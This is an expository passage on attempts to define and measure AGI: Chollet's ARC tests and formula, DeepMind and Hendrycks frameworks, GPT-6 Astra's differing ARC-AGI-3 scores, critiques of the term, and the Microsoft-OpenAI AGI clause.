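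Their proposal to drop realism is more convincing than this formula. A company choosing a model needs to know how well the model does on the company's tasks, and an average score over those tasks measures this whether or not a hidden quantity exists. Someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights, as with Legg and Hutter's measure.

Whether a common ability drives progress affects what training developers should pay for. If it does, training in a few subjects will improve many others at no extra cost. If not, as Epoch AI puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Epoch AI suggests testing models on a very unusual task and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. Such a task is hard for outsiders to find because they don't know what was in the models' training data.

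## Attempts to define AGI so that it can be measured

Epoch AI suggests testing models on tasks that nobody prepared them for, and a well-known attempt to measure intelligence is based on the same idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by writing their own knowledge into the program or training it on unlimited examples. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so they must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things. But with a chess program, the programmers may have done most of the learning.

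### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". In simplified form, each task adds this amount to a learner's score:

value × skill × G / (P + E)

Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is the level the learner has to reach. Chollet averages the amounts over all the tasks considered. He measures the other three terms by the lengths of computer programs, much as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of environments. H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that solves the task, and H(S | L) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of L, the learner before training.

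- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner already has: P = (H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S).
- E stands for experience, the new and relevant information that the learner receives during training, also as a share of H(S). A slow learner that needs to meet the same information several times has more experience counted against it than a fast learner.
- G stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution still missing when one has both the learner and T, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples: G = H(S | T, L) / H(S).

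Suppose the shortest solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. G is 0.4 for both. One needs 300 bits of experience to master the game and the other needs 600. If value and skill are both 1, the faster learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 and the slower one 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero, because G is zero when nothing is missing.

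Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labels on a line of numbers. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The very short rule that positive numbers are true fits both examples. But the next number, −0.1, is also "true". A learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than finding the simplest rule that fits past examples.

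Under this part of the definition, a learner oddly gets no credit for solving the puzzle of the lamp and the 100 switches, although many training methods would never find the correct rule. G is about zero because the shortest rule that fits a few hundred random examples is almost certainly the correct one. A physicist who found a short law in a mass of data would get no credit either.

No program can calculate H in every case, so Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as a test. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his paper, has "never heard of measuring generalization" and suspects that trying to maximise it would only produce something trivial. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts this. He thinks all intelligence is relative to a range of tasks, and he chooses the human range. He also believes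 that evolution specialised the human mind, and that people learn some things so quickly because of its built-in assumptions. This view is close to LeCun's, though Chollet keeps the word "general".

### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three grids before and after the same change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide the red shape until it touches the blue one. The solver has three tries and gets credit only if every square is right.

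Chollet tried to control what prior knowledge his puzzles require by leaving out language and everything people learn at school. They require only notions close to Spelke's core knowledge, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. To stop developers from preparing for particular puzzles, he kept 200 of the original 1,000 private. Three people with high IQs worked on the puzzles separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

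He also listed the test's weaknesses. He had not measured the generalisation difficulty of the puzzles or shown that success at them predicts success at other tasks, and he thought there might be shortcuts to solving them. That last worry grew when OpenAI's o3 model did far better than its predecessors. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A system with that much computing power might generate a huge number of answers and pick the one that fits best. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a more basic complaint: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird."

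Reasoning models have since come close to the maximum score on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves one of them has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems, something a correct answer on one grid can't show.

In 2019 Chollet had already suggested a better format, in which the solver would interact with a puzzle and be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, is similar. A player enters a small, unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, records whether the player succeeds and how many actions the player takes. It first tried the games on about 500 members of the public.

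### Why one model got two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a game's state to the model and returns the model's moves. The Standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress it when it gets long.

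ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
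| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is large in every row. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well at the lowest settings as at the highest. This suggests that its main difficulty in the Standard condition was keeping track of its earlier thinking rather than working out the games.

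The right score depends on what one wants to know. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes two ways an intelligence test can mislead. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's unconscious cues. Other test-takers do badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar. The 62.7% score could be seen as misleading in the second way, since few people would do well without their memory. But the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

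On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort took fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it took about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency.

But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. In Chollet's formula, what the player knew beforehand also counts against the player, and Astra had trained on far more material than any person could read. New games that need only basic concepts reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a system with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take the test, which, read strictly, would disqualify every large language model.

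ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games cover a small part of that ability, since they have fixed rules and definite goals and much of life has neither. The organisation said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence.

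### Levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, "Levels of AGI", grades systems without relying on any particular test. It separates a system's level of ability, which it calls performance, from its breadth, which it calls generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold".

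The performance scale runs from 0, for no AI, to 5, for systems that outperform everyone. As Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. DeepMind's AlphaGo performs at the Virtuoso level, but only at Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the AI systems of about 2024 reached only level 1, "Emerging AGI".

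Krakauer reads the framework differently and reports that it classed current systems as competent narrow AI, with none reaching any level of real AGI. A system could fit both descriptions if it was competent at a few tasks and much weaker across the full range. The disagreement shows that a grade on this scale means little without the list of tasks it was based on.

The word "most" causes a similar problem. Suppose one system performs at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and fails completely at the rest, while another performs at the 50th percentile on all of them. If "most" means more than half, the first system is rated a general virtuoso and the second only competent, even though the second is broader.

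Having only two categories of generality makes this worse, because a system that can do all office work but nothing else has to be either narrow or general. Finer categories describe such a system better. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for complex tasks in several domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split and grade generality in five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

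### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 a DeepMind group that included Shane Legg proposed a way to choose the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties that the group considers important for general intelligence. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

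They propose to measure the faculties in three stages:

1. Researchers test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group should check the results.
2. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. The researchers work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

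Burnell and colleagues presented three hypothetical profiles but no real ones. They found that there were few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many existing tests were public and therefore easy to train on.

The comparison group differs from the one in "Levels of AGI", and the choice of group can greatly change how a system ranks. If one adult in twenty can program, a system that writes clumsy but working code would outperform about 95% of a representative sample of adults, but might rank near the bottom among skilled programmers.

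Burnell and colleagues also say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging behind people means scoring below the median, most people would fail this test. Suppose people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong even for mental tests. Only one person in eleven would then be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, fewer than one in a thousand would be. The standard describes an unusually well-rounded person, or perhaps humanity as a whole.

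They recognise that a model's apparent intelligence depends on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. This is the problem that produced Astra's two scores. They prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use and because companies often don't reveal how its parts fit together. But if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history test no longer measures its memory. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

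### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and produced scores. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the sceptic Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human test scores, and gives each 10 of the 100 points.

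| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has several parts with example questions. Long-term storage includes remembering a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Retrieval includes not making things up, for instance when a user asks about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a system for a particular test, but two graders may give the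 same system different scores.

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original figures. Those figures no longer describe the best systems. Nobody can infer Astra's total score from its success at ARC-AGI-3, because abstract puzzles of that kind mainly test on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 had already earned seven of the ten points.

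The equal weights are easy to criticise, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did instead. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth one point, the same as planning. GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points for speed, on measures such as reaction time, even though it reads and writes much faster than people do.

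Adding the points also hides complete failures. A system could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would have given both models zero.

A deeper objection is that a theory of differences between people may not suit machines. The ten abilities come from correlations between people's test scores, whereas studies of language models have found between one and three main factors. Human tests also leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, because these don't distinguish one person from another. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding common-sense questions, such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Chollet argued in 2019 that existing IQ tests were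 not a sound basis for evaluating AI, partly because their assumptions about prior knowledge are not explicit.

The theory still has the practical advantage of covering many abilities that AI developers might not have thought to test. The largest gap between GPT-5 and an educated adult was its absence of long-term memory, rather than a lack of knowledge or mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind about how to treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses web search to make up for unreliable recall, or a very long prompt to make up for having no lasting memory. They think such workarounds make a system's abilities look broader than they are, and that long prompts won't be enough for work that builds up over weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools and give people the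 same ones. A search engine could therefore raise a system's standing under Burnell's framework but not under Hendrycks's.

### How the verdict on Astra depends on the test

In September 2026, after senior figures at Nvidia and OpenAI suggested that Astra was AGI, the AGI Society, which organises the yearly AGI conferences, assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found strong evidence that Astra met some of the tests and no evidence that it met others. Even OpenAI's own figures ranged from 97.6% on the hardest section of a mathematics benchmark to 41.4% on a benchmark for automating business tasks.

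The Society also pointed out that abilities spread over several related models are not necessarily abilities of Astra. For Turing's imitation game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof that would settle a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger, unreleased model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

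One of the tests was a list of ten tasks that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet in late 2024. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum post that reproduces Marcus's reaction to Astra, he knew of no AI that had done even one.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks sound more like superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of changing the subject after he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The objection has some force. Three of the ten tasks call for a book, a screenplay and a scientific discovery good enough to win a major prize, and nobody could reach eight without doing at least one of them, so very few people would pass. But other tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of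 a new film, so the prize-winning ones can't explain a score of zero. Part of the reason for the zero may be that nobody had yet given Astra the tasks under conditions Marcus would accept.

| Test | What it requires | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Learning unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | The same, relying on written notes | 62.7% |
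| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | 100% across ten abilities | No score on the project page |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Eight successes out of ten | No success by any AI that Marcus knew of |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | Impossible without a robot body |

The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak according to Scientific American, is the only one in the table that requires physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such work because they want to measure mental rather than physical ability. Their approach won't satisfy someone who wants a machine that can replace a cook.

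### What precision has achieved

None of these definitions is generally accepted. The AGI Society states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single one, because of the "general" in the name. More careful measurement is unlikely to change this, because researchers could agree on all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether to count physical tasks, whether to compare machines with typical adults or experts, and whether a system may use a search engine.

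Precise definitions have still made some claims possible to refute. ARC Prize's expectation that people would keep learning new games in fewer actions than machines was specific enough to test, and it proved wrong within months. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5's long-term memory at zero, which gave developers a similarly clear target. A company that claims to have fixed the problem can show it by having its system recall, a week later, something a user told it once.

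## Why the AGI label is disputed in research, business and public debate

AGI has no generally accepted definition, and many critics, including some who expect AI to change the world, now think the term itself is the problem.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She doesn't object to fuzzy words as such, since "love" and "justice" are fuzzy too. When the best programs could only read postcodes or filter spam, people used "AGI" to mean something far more capable, and listeners roughly understood them. It also seemed possible that AI would improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, so that a system would meet all the definitions of AGI at about the same time.

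AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven, so the best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Toner notes that serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI was already here, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with some tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. If somebody tells them that governments must act before AGI arrives, the first will think it is too late and the second may think there is plenty of time.

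Toner thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, because ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way earlier AI was not. Her argument depends on AI remaining jagged, or much better at some tasks than others, for some time. A system that beat people at every task would meet every definition based on ability, and only definitions that require something else, such as consciousness, would still be in dispute. But governments and companies have to make decisions before such a system exists.

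### Whether a useful definition is possible

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Julian Togelius (2025) doubts that anyone could define the term usefully, although he has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that can solve every possible problem, though few people who use the term mean anything so broad. He then considers a system that is good at the kinds of thinking that people do well, and asks whether these include falling in love, tying shoelaces or making a carbonara. It is also unclear how much training and instruction the system may have, or how quickly and cheaply it must work.

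Togelius's best definition of AGI is economic. An AGI would do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical things. It would need little instruction and would be as good and as cheap as an average professional. He thinks even this definition fails, because technology keeps changing which tasks are economically important. Monks used to copy manuscripts by hand, and people used to earn a living setting type. Taken literally, he says, the definition implies that humanity has already reached AGI several times.

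That is an exaggeration, since the printing press took over only one kind of intellectual work, and no single machine has ever done 90% of the intellectual work of its day. But the definition does need to change, and Togelius considers two options. One is to tie it to a date, so that AGI means a system that can do 90% of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. He thinks this definition would be too short-lived for such a famous concept. The other is to include every task that becomes valuable later, but then nobody could tell whether a system was AGI without waiting decades to see what work people invented.

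Fixing the date seems better than he allows. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods from a particular year, and they openly update the basket. "Able to do 90% of the desk work of 2025" is a clear target, though a clumsy name.

Togelius objects, more convincingly, that the term makes AGI sound like one thing that arrives on one day, and that it can suggest general intelligence is a single quantity. People are free to hold these views, he writes, but they should argue for them and "not smuggle them in via terminology". Here the dispute about the term does depend on the dispute about the property. If one underlying ability drives a model's performance on most tasks, it makes some sense to name the point at which that ability reaches the human level, but there is little reason to expect such a point if developers have to improve each ability separately.

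Shane Legg, who suggested the name, also accepts that AGI is hard to define and may be better seen as a spectrum. Togelius says he differs from Legg only in taking this as a reason to stop using the term.

### An essentially contested concept

Dozens of definitions have not ended the disagreement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) uses an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie to explain why. Gallie called some concepts in politics, art and morality "essentially contested". People who understand these concepts never stop disagreeing about how to apply them, because the words express approval as well as describe. Two people might agree on every fact about how a country holds elections and distributes wealth, but disagree about whether it is a real democracy because they value different things about democracy.

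"Intelligence" has several of the features on Gallie's list. It is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and rival groups know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones cites researchers who claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

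Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun and his colleagues deny that it is general. Aguilera Briones doesn't decide whether AGI meets this condition, and claims only that AGI's partial fit with Gallie's conditions supports the prediction that more evidence about what systems can do will not settle the argument by itself.

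As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human test profiles or efficient learning did not, and the evidence about replacing workers needed for the economic definitions was missing. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other researchers might reach different verdicts, as might anyone testing newer systems.

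Some of the dispute may be easier to resolve than Gallie's idea suggests. Aguilera Briones also says that the leading definitions measure different quantities. If so, giving each quantity its own name, as physicists did with mass and weight, would remove most of the confusion. People would still compete over which quantity to call AGI. That competition matters because, as Aguilera Briones points out, whoever sets the definition decides when AGI can be announced, and the announcement can affect a company's value, trigger regulation and redirect research money. Aguilera Briones therefore wants governments to check who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who verifies that a system meets it and who can change it.

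### Six traps for researchers

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues are more concerned with what the word does to research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper, they describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus: Researchers who use the same word seem to share a goal, so they never discuss what they disagree about.
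- Supercharging bad science: Nobody can refute a claim about a vague concept. Researchers can also try things out to see what happens and later present the results as if they had tested a hypothesis about AGI.
- Presuming value-neutrality: People treat a choice about what is worth having as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example.
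- Goal lottery: A goal becomes popular because of money, fashion or luck. They include OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work, and the pursuit of top benchmark scores that say little about how useful a model is.
- Generality debt: Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts now.
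- Normalised exclusion: A few large companies set goals for technology that is supposed to serve everyone, with little input from the people it will affect or from experts in other fields.

Generality debt makes systems harder to test. Engineers can test a program that reads chest X-rays on images from the kinds of patients it will serve. If a company sells a system as able to do anything, its normal operating conditions are hard to define, so it is hard to test whether the system works. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs and success on data the system has never seen. They cite a finding that most papers leave the meaning unspecified.

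The paper doesn't measure how much harm the word itself causes. Researchers would still chase benchmark scores, and large companies would still own most of the computers, if nobody had coined "AGI". The case against the word is more convincing for the illusion of consensus and for generality debt, since both depend directly on people using a broad word without explaining it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they admit that some proposals avoid some of the traps. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", for example, openly discusses why people disagree. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "general"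 sound so promising that the words will feed hype however carefully researchers define them.

If the field does want one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal could also create an illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such disagreements by democratic debate, which could also produce a definition of AGI.

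Joanna Bryson complained that "AGI" was a pejorative, and her complaint would apply even if the term were clearly defined, because it would still have divided AI researchers into those working on the real problem and those working on trifles. "Narrow AI" was nearly as disparaging as "weak AI", the label Goertzel had wanted to avoid. Bryson's objection has lost some of its force now that the largest AI companies say they are building general systems, though a researcher with a modest, specific project may still find it harder to get attention.

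### Who benefits from the word

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender, both prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that the term mainly serves people who are raising money. They describe AGI as a vague name for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance, and say the term helps technology executives attract private and public money while avoiding responsibility for present problems.

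Hanna and Bender give several examples of promises about AGI. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said at the White House that AGI was coming "very, very soon" while helping to announce Stargate, a huge programme of data centres for OpenAI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. If a future machine will solve a problem, there seems less reason to spend money on that problem now. Hanna and Bender think such promises also helped to justify a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had just passed.

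A vague promise is especially useful to someone raising money, because nobody can show that it has failed. But companies also benefit from many terms with a clear meaning, such as "cancer drug", so a term can help to sell something without being empty. People who warn about AI also use the term "AGI". Hanna and Bender themselves mention Yudkowsky, who fears that a machine far more intelligent than people will escape human control and who has nothing to sell to data-centre investors. Hanna and Bender also call ChatGPT proficient at only one thing, predicting words from other words. That describes its training much better than it describes the range of tasks people now use such models for.

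### The AGI clause

For several years the term also had a legal effect. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement contained an "AGI clause". According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause defined AGI by economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter does, and would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI.

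Under the clause, OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would lose if it did. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

The companies also appear to have agreed on a much more exact test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports from December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. It isn't clear how this fits with Fortune's account that the decision was OpenAI's alone.

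Such a threshold is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, though someone would still have to judge whether a system could earn profits it had not yet earned. But profit has little to do with generality. A narrow program that chose advertisements extremely well might pass the test, while a machine that could learn any job would fail if its makers gave it away. A system could also start to qualify as AGI only because electricity got cheaper. This may not have mattered to the two companies, which needed a test for dividing up money.

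In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft ended OpenAI's sole authority to declare AGI and required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. In its summary of the new terms, OpenAI (2025) didn't specify which definition of AGI the panel would use. Six months later the companies removed the AGI clause from the agreement.

| | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a declaration of AGI | Depends on the expert panel | None |
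| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is ending most transfers of this research |

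The October terms had already removed much of the danger for Microsoft, which would have kept access to OpenAI's models even after AGI. The Irish Times' description of a complete cut-off fits the older terms better. Under the October terms, though, the word "AGI" still determined how long OpenAI had to pay. The April announcement (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention AGI and says that payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty", and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, so worries about AGI were only part of the reason for the new deal.

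A lot of money was at stake. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that between July and September 2026 Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, nearly 11% of its total revenue. Microsoft didn't say how much of this came from revenue-sharing payments and how much from payments for cloud computing. The April terms still applied as of late October 2026.

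Two companies with good lawyers tried letting one of them decide whether AGI had been achieved, using a profit threshold, and using a panel of experts, and then chose to do without the concept. That is fairly strong evidence against using AGI as a trigger in a contract. It is weaker evidence against using the word elsewhere, since most conversations don't need a verdict that both sides will accept with billions of dollars at stake.

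### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after the clause disappeared. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters. Spyglass quotes a report from The New Stack in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

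These statements are carefully hedged, and some are stronger than others. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), left out the hedges. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute it. By September 2026, Brockman could make any claim about AGI without changing what either company owed.

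Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, he added that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration in 2026. Yet TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* says that shortly before the post he had called the term effectively meaningless.

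Gary Marcus responded within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim it was AGI. Another critic complained in Information Age that people were moving "far too quickly" from results on particular tests to talk of an AGI era.

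Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show he is wrong. His claim is plausible if AGI means a system that can handle a very wide range of tasks expressed in words, but the evidence doesn't support it if AGI means a system that can learn anything a person can. Because he gave no definition, his critics had no specific claim to refute. Hanna and Bender's argument fits this episode well.

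Executives have continued to use the word in different ways since the announcements. On 23 November 2026, eleven weeks after Huang's post, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote on X in support of an OpenAI proposal for more transparency. Sina's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reports that he said everyone in the industry was working to build safe AGI that truly benefits humanity. He used the term for a shared aim, as people had before anyone claimed to have achieved AGI.

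Other leaders have tried to avoid the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI", and LeCun prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence" or "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly questioned whether AGI is a useful term, though Aguilera Briones notes that his company still raises money by promising to build it. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, even though Meta was working on it.

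### The case for keeping it

Even Toner says the term "had a good run". A loose name was enough to bring together the few researchers who wanted to build broadly capable machines, and a strict definition might have excluded useful ideas before anyone knew which would work.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended the term "AGI" by arguing that a goal can be meaningful even if its boundary is vague. He compares AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. People disagree about where the Bay Area begins, but a driver leaving New York can still sensibly say they are going there. Everyone will agree on which way to turn for several days, and the driver needs an exact address only near the end.

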